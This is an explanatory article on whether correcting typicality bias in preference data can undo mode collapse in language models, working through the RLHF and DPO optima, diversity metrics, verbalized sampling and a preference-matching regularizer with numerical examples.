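# Can redesigned preference data undo mode collapse without changing the training objective?

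## Preference training, mode collapse and the two explanations

In mode collapse, a language model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many valid answers to a prompt. It becomes visible when someone sends the same open-ended request many times and compares the answers. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant in several training stages, and the stage that uses human preferences has received most of the blame. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the preference data or in the objective that the training optimizes.

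A person asked for a metaphor about time might compare it to a river, a thief or a tide. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sent the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" fifty times to each of 15 assistant models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used another language model to label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 604 answers (80.5%). A sculptor was second, appearing in 138, partly because some models gave several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

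Models can behave quite differently at an earlier stage of training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) prompted an early version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Its completions compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm.

Each river answer is fine on its own, so a user who asks only once won't notice the loss of variety. The rarer answers haven't vanished. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) described the responses to an almost identical prompt as two clusters, river and weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined responses that Jiang's team had collected and found one dominant comparison and a tail of rare ones, including weaving at 3.3%. This is good news for repairing collapse, because raising a small probability is easier than creating an answer from nothing.

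### From base model to preference pairs

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model on prompts with written answers until it replies in that form. Preference training follows, using judgments from annotators, who may be people or other models and who mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. The two responses and their label form a preference pair. The label usually doesn't record how much better the preferred response was. Developers often finish with further reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked. The finished assistant is called the instruct model.

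Some of the narrowing happens before preference training. Fortier and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two open model families whose developers publish a checkpoint for each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers to most prompts already had an average similarity in meaning above 0.7, where 1 is the maximum. Preference training raised this only modestly.

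They trace the model's preferred comparisons back to pretraining. When they fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, it settled on a preferred comparison for four of five test topics. Adding one example that used the preferred comparison raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one implausible example ("Time is a sandwich...") had no effect. For the topic of time, the model adopted the odd comparison only after five to seven copies. The experiment was small, with one 8-billion-parameter model and one kind of task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on model and dataset. Still, preference training can start from a model whose outputs have already narrowed, and better preference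 labels would then have to repair that narrowing as well as any caused by preference labels.

### The reward, the penalty and the optimum

Annotators supply comparisons, while optimization needs a number for each response. The Bradley-Terry model links the two. It gives every response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the gap between the rewards:

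P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two responses have equal rewards, annotators are equally likely to prefer either one. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Conversely, a 60/40 split among annotators implies a gap of about 0.41. Developers fit the rewards by choosing the values that make the observed labels most likely, so any taste the annotators share ends up in the reward, whether or not it relates to quality.

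In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers then train the model, written π, to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses that π itself generates. The second term is KL regularization. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses, and it is zero when the trained model matches the reference model π_ref, usually the checkpoint from which preference training starts. The weight β sets the price of moving away. Without such a price the model would drift towards whatever text exploits errors in the reward.

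This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, so the ideal trained distribution, π_opt, is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). To prove that this is the optimum, we can solve the equation for the reward, which gives r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π_opt.

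The role of β is easiest to see with two answers, a and b. Z cancels, which leaves

π_opt(a)/π_opt(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r_a − r_b)/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum et al., 2025) uses the example of a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic geometry and 40% use coordinates. If the reference model produces both kinds equally often and the reward gap is 0.41, as a 60/40 split implies, the trained model reproduces the 60/40 split with β = 1. The split is 52/48 with β = 5, 69/31 with β = 0.5 and 98/2 with β = 0.1. A high β keeps the model near the reference, so preferences have little effect. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward.

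If two answers have exactly equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 for every β, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Slocum and colleagues also argue that when a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal RLHF model will still pick one of them nearly all the time. According to the formula, this happens only if the reference model already strongly favors one word, or if the rewards differ slightly and β is much smaller than the difference.

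Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), reaches the same target without a separate reward model. The solution above expresses the reward gap between two responses through the probabilities that the trained and reference models give them, with Z cancelling again. Substituting this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that developers can compute directly from the pairs. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), it is

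L = −E log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Minimizing this loss is a form of classification, and it needs no reinforcement learning. Given unlimited pairs and a flexible enough model, the minimum is π_opt for the reward that the labels imply. Real runs have limited pairs and stop early, so they can produce a different policy. DPO is convenient for experiments because rebuilding the preference pairs and rerunning the same loss with the same β changes only the data.

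### Counting different answers

To measure diversity, researchers first have to decide when two answers are the same. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The same story with new character names does not count as different. Their measure, distinct_k, takes k samples (10 in the benchmark), sorts them into groups of equivalent answers and counts the groups. The small classifier that sorts them matched human labels on 79 of 100 held-out pairs, so the score for a single prompt is noisy and averages are more reliable.

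Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, report an average distinct_k of 8.78 for the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and 2.56 for the instruct version. When they asked the post-trained model to invent a monster with a backstory for a game set underground, all ten answers were translucent child spirits, with names like Hollow Echo and Glimmerwraith.

Mean embedding distance is a continuous measure. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The metric is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over every pair of responses, and it is 0 when all the responses are identical.

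The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate an effective number of different answers. For K samples, the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the K × K similarity matrix divided by K, which add up to one. It is 1 when all the samples are identical and K when no two samples have any similarity.

The measures can give conflicting results. The table shows their values for 16 idealized samples, in which answers from the same group are identical and answers from different groups have nothing in common.

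| How 16 samples divide | Number of distinct answers | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 2 | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| 15 and 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| 16 different answers | 16 | 1.00 | 16.00 |

Unlike the other two measures, a plain count doesn't reflect how uneven the distribution is. Embedding similarity can overstate convergence because answers to the same prompt share a topic and style even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between same-prompt answers that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded the 0.8 threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had used as a sign of convergence. The same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real convergence remained. Embedding scores are therefore safer for comparing two models on the same prompts than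 for judging one model in isolation.

None of these measures accounts for the quality of the answers. On NoveltyBench, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, against 5.24 for Llama 3.1 8B. But the 1B model scored lower on the benchmark's utility measure (2.81 against 3.76), which gives no credit for repeats and weights each new answer by quality. The base version of Qwen3-4B satisfied the explicit constraints in IFEval, an instruction-following test, only 35% of the time, against 82% for the instruct version. Part of the fall from 8.78 to 2.56 may therefore come from losing bad answers.

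On tasks with checkable answers, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separates the two effects by computing the embedding distance over all samples and again over only the correct ones. A drop that appears only in the first measurement reflects the removal of errors, while a drop that remains in the second reflects a loss of valid answers. In the paper's Olmo 3 models, the share of the drop due to lost valid answers varied a good deal from task to task. Stories and metaphors have no answer key, so researchers have to use a reward model or another judge of quality.

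### Would corrected labels be enough?

In a 2023 preprint, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the variety of models' answers, both to a single input and across different inputs. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the models and training recipes have changed, but later work points the same way. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) had models simulate 150 different people, naming the colour they associated with each of 199 words, and also judge which concepts were alike. Across five pairs of models, those with preference training generally showed less human-like variety than those without it.

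Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of mode collapse to the preference data. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and annotators share this preference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus a term α · log π_ref(y|x), where α measures typicality bias, and they estimate a positive α from existing preference data. When many coffee jokes are equally funny, the familiarity term decides between them, and a model that optimizes this reward tells the same one five times in a row.

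On a strong reading of this view, typicality-corrected labels would suffice with α = 0. The closed-form optimum supports this if the good answers tie on quality, because removing the bias then makes their rewards equal, and ordinary KL-regularized training preserves their relative proportions at any β. Zhang, Yu and colleagues claim only that the bias "exacerbates the algorithmic causes of mode collapse". Their remedy is a prompt that asks for several answers with probabilities, so it doesn't test what corrected labels would do.

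Slocum and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the training objective. In their geometry example, unbiased annotators split 60/40 and the reward represents the split correctly, but at β = 0.1 the coordinate solutions, which the minority prefers, still fall to 2%. This is preference collapse, the near-disappearance of a minority preference despite a correct reward. Raising β would bring the coordinate solutions back, but it would also weaken every other preference, including those against unsafe or false answers. On this account, correcting the labels may be necessary, but the training objective also has to change.

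Much of the disagreement depends on how often good answers are equally good. Two such coffee jokes may have rewards so close that the objective would barely favor either one at any plausible β, and in that case biased labels cause most of the collapse. If correcting the labels leaves real differences in taste that are large compared with β, the objective will sharpen them.

Comparing a base model with its instruct version can't separate the two explanations, because the models differ in both data and objective. The pairs in Murthy and colleagues' study have the same flaw, since the model with preference training got both new labels and a new loss. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) comes closer by comparing Llama 3.1 8B under six training objectives on a shift from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news. With training on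 the source domain only, the objective mattered a great deal. Semantic diversity on the news task was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 with KTO (a method that learns from single good-or-bad labels), 0.24 with DPO and 0.21 with PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm. When the recipe instead relied on supervised fine-tuning for the news domain, the objective hardly mattered, and all six scored 0.30 or 0.31.

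A cleaner experiment changes only the labels or only the loss, and keeps β, the reference model and the amount of training fixed. If ordinary DPO on typicality-corrected pairs restored the variety among valid answers to the reference model's level, the data would be enough to explain the collapse in that setting. If the answers still became less varied, that would point to the objective. Karouzos and colleagues wrote that no existing study had separated the effect of the method from that of the data.

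Samuel and colleagues keep standard DPO and build pairs in which the preferred response is the more unusual of two that score about equally well. These labels introduce a bias towards unusual text rather than only removing one towards typical text. A gain from them shows that data can offset the narrowing, but not whether the old labels, the objective or pretraining caused it.

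## What correcting typicality bias would change

The data explanation of mode collapse comes with a formula, so one can work out on paper what corrected labels would do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues write the reward behind annotators' choices as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how well the response does its job, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability a base model assigns to it, a measure of how typical the text is. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The weight α sets how much typicality adds to the reward. With α = 0.5, a response that is twice as probable as an equally good one gets 0.35 more reward, and annotators would choose it about 59% of the time.

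The psychological findings behind this term are mostly older than chatbots, so the team also looked for the bias in preference data.

### Estimating α from human ratings

HelpSteer is a dataset of model responses that people rated for correctness and separately for overall helpfulness. The team paired responses to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs. For each response, they computed the average log-likelihood per token (a word or piece of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model that uses the difference in this average to predict which response in a pair has the higher helpfulness rating. The coefficient on that difference, which estimates α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM (standard error 0.07 for both). A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 times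 the odds of the higher rating with Llama's likelihoods and 1.47 times with GLM's.

A second fit used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for the difference in correctness instead of matching on it. The estimates fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

People rated responses as more helpful when a base model gave them higher probability, but it is less clear that a preference for familiar text is the reason. Correctness is only part of what makes a response helpful. Of two answers with no factual errors, one may be better organized or more complete, and a base model trained on a lot of competent prose may well give that one the higher probability. Two responses with the same correctness rating can also differ in how correct they are, since a rating scale has few steps. In either case, the estimate of α would be positive even if annotators had no preference for typicality itself.

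Likelihood tracks quality at the bottom of the range, where garbled text is both improbable and bad. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range, and human writing isn't at the most probable end either. A linear term like α · log π_ref can't fit that curve. If many HelpSteer pairs lie where likelier text really is better, the fit will treat that difference in quality as bias.

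The reported odds ratios are weak evidence that this happens. They imply that the gap in average log-likelihood between two responses has a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token in the matched pairs and about 1.3 in the full set, so pairs that differ in correctness also tend to differ more in likelihood. We would expect this if some responses were worse all round, and matching on one rating removes only part of such a difference.

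The paper's appendix extends the check to four more preference datasets and five smaller base models. For 2,500 pairs from each dataset, the team counted how often the base model gave the higher probability to the preferred response. The rates range from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% for chance. The text puts the excess at 4 to 12 points, but the lowest values in the chart are below that, and with 2,500 pairs, 51.6% is within the margin of error of chance. The pairs were not matched on quality, so we would see this result if base models had a slight ability to recognize better text.

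One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, was labeled by GPT-4 rather than people. Agreement there was between 57.5% and 60.2%, higher than the 51.6% to 56.4% on the human-labeled summaries in OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. A habit of human readers can explain the GPT-4 labels only if GPT-4 learned it from people, which is possible but can't be determined from these counts.

Evidence about model judges is mixed. Nik Khah and Bahreini had checkpoints from two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, choose the better of two short stories, and they held length fixed in the analysis. The OLMo-2 base model's probability of picking a story rose by about 6 percentage points for each nat per token by which it was more predictable than the other. The HelpSteer estimate implies about 14 points for evenly matched responses. The Zephyr judges slightly favoured the less predictable story,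 with wide intervals. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training hardly changed how much any judge favoured predictable stories. These are small models reading fiction, so the result doesn't contradict the human ratings in HelpSteer, but it suggests that α varies with the annotator and the kind of text. If so, subtracting 0.57 everywhere wouldn't correct the labels.

A cleaner test would vary how familiar a text is while holding its quality fixed, but this is hard to do. In a follow-up experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get less predictable stories from one Zephyr model. The methods that made the stories less predictable also damaged some of them, often enough that no clean comparison met the minimum quality standard they had set in advance.

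### How the bias becomes an exponent

Suppose the estimate is right and the term is pure bias. The optimum of KL-regularized training is the reference probability times exp(r/β), up to a constant. Putting the biased reward into it gives

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r_true/β + (α/β) · log π_ref(y|x) )

The second part of the exponential is just π_ref raised to the power α/β, so the two factors combine:

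π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than one. Raising a distribution to a power above one and rescaling it shifts probability from less likely outputs to more likely ones, as lowering the sampling temperature does.

Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and after rescaling the top answer has 78%. With β = 0.1, γ is 6, the top answer has over 98%, and the third answer appears about once in 47,000 samples.

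| Labels and rewards | β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| α = 0.5, equal true rewards | 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| α = 0.5, equal true rewards | 0.1 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.002% |
| α = 0, equal true rewards | any | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| α = 0, first answer better by 0.2 | 0.5 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| α = 0, first answer better by 0.2 | 0.1 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
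| α = 0.5, first answer better by 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0003% |

The fourth row is the best case for the data view. When α = 0, the exponent is 1, so the distribution is the original 60, 30 and 10 at any β, with no change to the loss.

The exponent depends only on the ratio α/β, so halving the bias and doubling the KL penalty have the same effect on tied answers. When answers differ in r_true, fixing the data first has a practical advantage, because doubling β also halves the influence of r_true, while correcting the labels leaves it unchanged.

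It also means that the bias and the objective are hard to separate as causes of collapse. The same α of 0.5 produces mild collapse at one β and almost total collapse at another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that biased preference data could drive collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization, but by their own formula, the severity also depends on β, which the developer chooses.

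The example treats each answer as one fixed string. In real text, an idea can be phrased in many ways, and the exponent acts on each phrasing separately. Suppose the first answer's probability of 0.6 is split evenly across six phrasings, while the second answer is always worded the same way. With γ = 2, the second answer ends up with 56% and the first with 38%. So the bias can make an idea with a stock phrasing more likely than one that was more common overall.

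Plugging the HelpSteer estimate into γ has a similar problem, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, whereas the regression used the average per token. For a one-token answer, such as a color, the two are the same. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total, which makes γ only 1.06 at β = 0.1. Even an exponent this close to 1 changes the odds a lot, because whole responses differ in log-probability by tens of nats. If two equally good responses lie one standard deviation apart in typicality, the bias multiplies the ratio of their probabilities in the trained model by 1.42^(1/β), which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 33 at β = 0.1.

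### What corrected labels would leave in place

Correcting typicality bias works best when the answers tie in true reward. If the first answer instead has a true advantage of 0.2, with α set to zero and β kept at 0.1, its probability still rises from 60% to about 92%. That advantage is small, since annotators with no typicality bias would prefer the first answer only 55% of the time. Correcting the labels helps, because the biased version of the same case gives 99.8%, but most of the variety is lost either way. Preference collapse is the extreme form of this loss.

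The effect also depends on which answer is truly better. If the third answer is better by 0.2 instead, the split at β = 0.1 becomes 37%, 18% and 45%, which is more even than the reference model's. Corrected labels narrow the output most when the best answer was already the most common.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe ties in true quality as common in creative writing, and add that approximate ties are enough for their argument. How close the ties must be depends on β. At β = 0.1, the true rewards of two answers must differ by less than about 0.01 to keep the odds between them within 10% of the reference model's. Annotators would have to split no more unevenly than 50.2 to 49.8, and confirming a split that even would take well over 100,000 comparisons of the same two answers. For jokes and metaphors, where tastes differ and no answer is much better than another, one can hope that true rewards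 come this close on average, but nobody can check this for each prompt.

The formula also uses one symbol for two models. In the reward, π_ref is a base model whose probabilities measure typicality. In the KL penalty, π_ref is the starting checkpoint, which has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already. Writing π_base for the first and π_start for the second gives

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · π_base(y|x)^(α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

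With α = 0 and tied rewards, the result is π_start. Suppose supervised fine-tuning has already changed the base model's probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to 85%, 12% and 3%. Biased labels with α = β = 0.5 would push the top answer to 93%. Corrected labels would bring it back to 85%, but not to the base model's 60%.

A story-writing experiment adds to the evidence from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 similarity scores that starting checkpoints are narrowed in this way. Nik Khah and Bahreini had every public checkpoint of OLMo-2 and Zephyr write 20 stories for each of ten prompts, and measured each story's surprisal (how unlikely its text was) under a base model from the other family. Surprisal per token for Zephyr's stories was 24.9% lower after supervised fine-tuning than before it, and 24.0% lower after DPO. For OLMo-2 the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%, so nearly all of the change came before preference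 training.

This is also an indirect test of the typicality model, and the results don't fit it especially well. If preference labels strongly rewarded text that base models assign high probability, DPO should have made the stories more predictable to an outside base model, but in both families the stories became slightly less predictable. The test is weak because DPO also changes many other things about a story, and because predictability isn't the same as the number of different answers a model gives to a prompt.

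OLMo-2's finished model, on the other hand, assigned stories a higher log-likelihood than its base model did, by 0.12 nats per token for stories from the supervised stage and 0.57 for the DPO stories. Preference training seems to have moved the writing towards a style specific to the OLMo-2 family. A correction based on a base model's likelihoods would miss that kind of narrowing.

### Verbalized sampling, a prompt in place of new labels

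Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not train a model on corrected labels, though they mention less biased reward models as future work. They propose changing the prompt instead. In verbalized sampling, a user who wants a coffee joke asks for five with their probabilities and then draws one from the list.

The theory behind it assumes a model so collapsed that every prompt has only one possible completion. When the prompt asks for one joke, the completion is the base model's most likely joke. When it asks for a list of five, the completion is one fixed list, and drawing from it at random gives each joke a 20% chance. When it asks for jokes with probabilities, the completion is one fixed distribution, and drawing according to the stated probabilities can reproduce the base model's proportions if those probabilities are accurate. The proof does not establish that models state accurate probabilities.

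The team tried this on one question, "Name a US state", using a corpus of about 900 million web documents to estimate how often each state ought to appear. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.14 from the web frequencies, compared with 0.44 for a plain list and 0.54 for repeated direct requests. Claude 4 Sonnet gave similar results. The team calls the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right for a single question with 50 possible answers.

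Other work supports the premise that models can describe a spread of answers they no longer produce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), more than 94% of calls gave the same option when the prompt asked for a random choice among equally likely ones. On some prompts the favored option led by more than 14 nats, a ratio of over a million to one, which no temperature allowed by a commercial interface would undo. Such a gap is hard to explain by typicality bias alone. A uniform distribution raised to any power γ is still uniform, and even if the base model had preferred one option two to one, γ would have to be about 20. For one-token answers and the HelpSteer estimate of α, that requires a β of about 0.03.

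The theory of verbalized sampling does not depend on why the model collapsed. If the training objective had caused the collapse despite unbiased labels, the model would respond to the prompt in the same way. The prompt's success is therefore good evidence that the rarer answers survive in the weights, but it gives no evidence about whether annotators' preference for typical answers suppressed them.

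Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that the method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting in creative writing. The table gives their averages over about ten models, with embedding distance multiplied by 100. It also includes results from a smaller study in which people rated how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
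|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embedding distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embedding distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Much of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once. Measured by embedding distance, a plain list without probabilities accounts for about two thirds of the improvement for poems and almost nine tenths for jokes. This makes sense, because a model that writes five jokes in a row can see the first four and avoid repeating them. Human raters saw a bigger contribution from the probabilities in poems and stories, where the plain list had barely helped. Quality scores assigned by Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by about one point out of 100 for poems and jokes and by three for stories, with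 larger drops for smaller models.

The team used the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 to test how much of the lost diversity the prompt recovers. The base model scored 22.5 on embedding distance. After DPO, the model scored 5.3 with direct requests and about 15 with verbalized sampling, two thirds of the base model's score. The comparison measured diversity but not quality, so the missing third could have come from bad answers.

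In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also compared prompts and found that asking for as many valid answers as possible produced the most diverse set, ahead of asking for one or two at a time. On open-ended factual questions, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling covered only slightly more of the valid answers than the plain list did, 67% compared with 64%.

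Changing a model's weights can add variety beyond what prompting produces. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tests a method that restores some of the base model's layers in the post-trained model. When every model was given the same verbalized-sampling prompt and produced 128 answers per question, the models with restored layers gave the most diverse answers in all three families tested, and a high share of those answers were still correct.

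## Exact rewards and a biased reference model

Unlimited comparisons from annotators without typicality bias would yield a reward that matches people's preferences exactly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, assume such an oracle reward, so more accurate labels couldn't improve the result. They find that KL-regularized training still produces a model that doesn't match people's preferences, because its optimum also depends on the reference model and on β.

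Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, and the reference model gives A 90% and B 10%. The reward gap for a 60/40 split is log 1.5, about 0.41, so the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of 9 to 1 by exp(0.41/β). With β = 1 the odds become 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, and B appears in about 7% of outputs, even though 40% of people prefer it. With β = 0.1 the odds become 9 × 1.5¹⁰, about 519 to 1, and B appears in about 0.2% of outputs.

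The table compares this reference model with two others. People prefer A by 60 to 40 in every row.

| Reference model's share for A | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |

At β = 1 the trained model keeps most of the reference model's bias, and at β = 0.1 it exaggerates the majority's preference. When the reference model gives A only 10%, a β of about 0.16 gives 60/40, but another prompt would need another value. When it gives A 90%, no β works, because the reward also favors A and can only raise its share. Early stopping, which Xiao and colleagues discuss as a partial remedy, doesn't help there either, because training moves A's share from 90% towards 93% (at β = 1) or 99.8% (at β = 0.1), which is away from 60%.

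Xiao and colleagues introduced the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives an answer almost no probability and the reward can't compensate. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

To look for collapse in practice, they drew two responses to each prompt and compared how the reference model and the reward model divided probability between the two responses. The reference model's split was usually close to 100/0 or 0/100, while the reward model's splits were much more even. They suspect that response length is part of the reason, since every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. If one response is 20 tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log probability by half a nat, it is about 22,000 times less likely. A lopsided split between two strings therefore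 doesn't show that the reference model gives one idea more probability than the other.

### The preference-matching regularizer

The target in this analysis is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward). In the example, exp(0.41) = 1.5, so A and B would appear in the ratio 1.5 to 1, which is 60/40. Xiao and colleagues looked for a regularizer R that makes this the optimum. For one prompt with answers numbered i, the objective is

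Σ π_i · (r_i + R(π_i))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the derivative with respect to π_i must have the same value λ for every answer:

r_i + d/dπ_i [π_i · R(π_i)] = λ

The target distribution satisfies r_i = log π_i + constant. Substituting this gives d/dπ [π · R(π)] = −log π + constant, and integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

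The constants C₁ and C₂ don't affect which policy is optimal. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy, and so does C₂/π, which averages to C₂ times the number of answers. The remaining term, −log π, averages over the model's outputs to their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. The preference-matching objective is therefore expected reward plus entropy.

With β = 1, the KL penalty contributes −log π + log π_ref. The new regularizer drops the reference model term and keeps only −log π. The weight on the entropy must be exactly 1 because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the units of the reward. A smaller weight would favor the majority. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact optimum.

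### Why text needs the reference model

The regularizer works as intended for a choice between two drinks, but Xiao and colleagues found that it could produce nonsense when applied to text. After preference-matching training, OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model chooses among, so OPT was close to picking words at random. Llama-2-7B did better, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 after standard RLHF, but it wrote that birds fly south for the winter because the climate in the north suits them best, and then repeated the sentence.

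The failure comes from the number of possible strings. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, and almost all are gibberish. If probability is proportional to exp(reward), a good answer matches their combined probability only if its reward exceeds theirs by about 104. A gap of 2 already reflects a strong preference, so fitting a reward model to human comparisons shouldn't be expected to produce gaps of 104. In standard RLHF, the reference model prevents this failure by giving gibberish almost no probability.

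Different wordings of a sensible answer also count separately, as they do under typicality bias. If A has six equally good wordings and B has only one, each wording of A gets 1.5 times the probability of B, so A gets 90% in total. So even with an exact reward for every string, removing the reference model doesn't guarantee a 60/40 split between ideas.

Xiao and colleagues bring the reference model back as a filter. In their conditional version, responses that have at least a threshold probability τ under the reference model get the regularizer −log π, and all others get the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. The optimum is

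π(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)) where π_ref(y|x) ≥ τ

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)) elsewhere

Responses above the threshold appear in the proportions people prefer. In the example, both answers pass a threshold of 0.05, and the split is 60/40. B falls below a threshold of 0.2 and gets 6%, slightly less than the 7% from ordinary training at β = 1. The method can't restore the preferred share of an answer that the reference model has made too rare to pass the threshold.

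Xiao and colleagues used PPO to train Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons between assistant replies. For each test prompt, they compared how the trained model and the reward model divide probability between two responses. Their metric, preference matching divergence, is the KL divergence of the trained model's division from the reward model's. The table shows the setting with the largest improvement for each model.

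| Model and training | Matching divergence | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, conditional, τ = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, standard RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, conditional, τ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by just under 30% for Llama and 41% for OPT. At other values of β, the best threshold gave smaller reductions, down to 13% for Llama at β = 0.1. The remaining divergence is still large, averaging 1.57 for Llama. A model that put all its probability on one response where the reward model divides 60/40 would score 0.51 or 0.92, depending on the response. The trained Llama model therefore often strongly favors responses that the reward model ranks lower.

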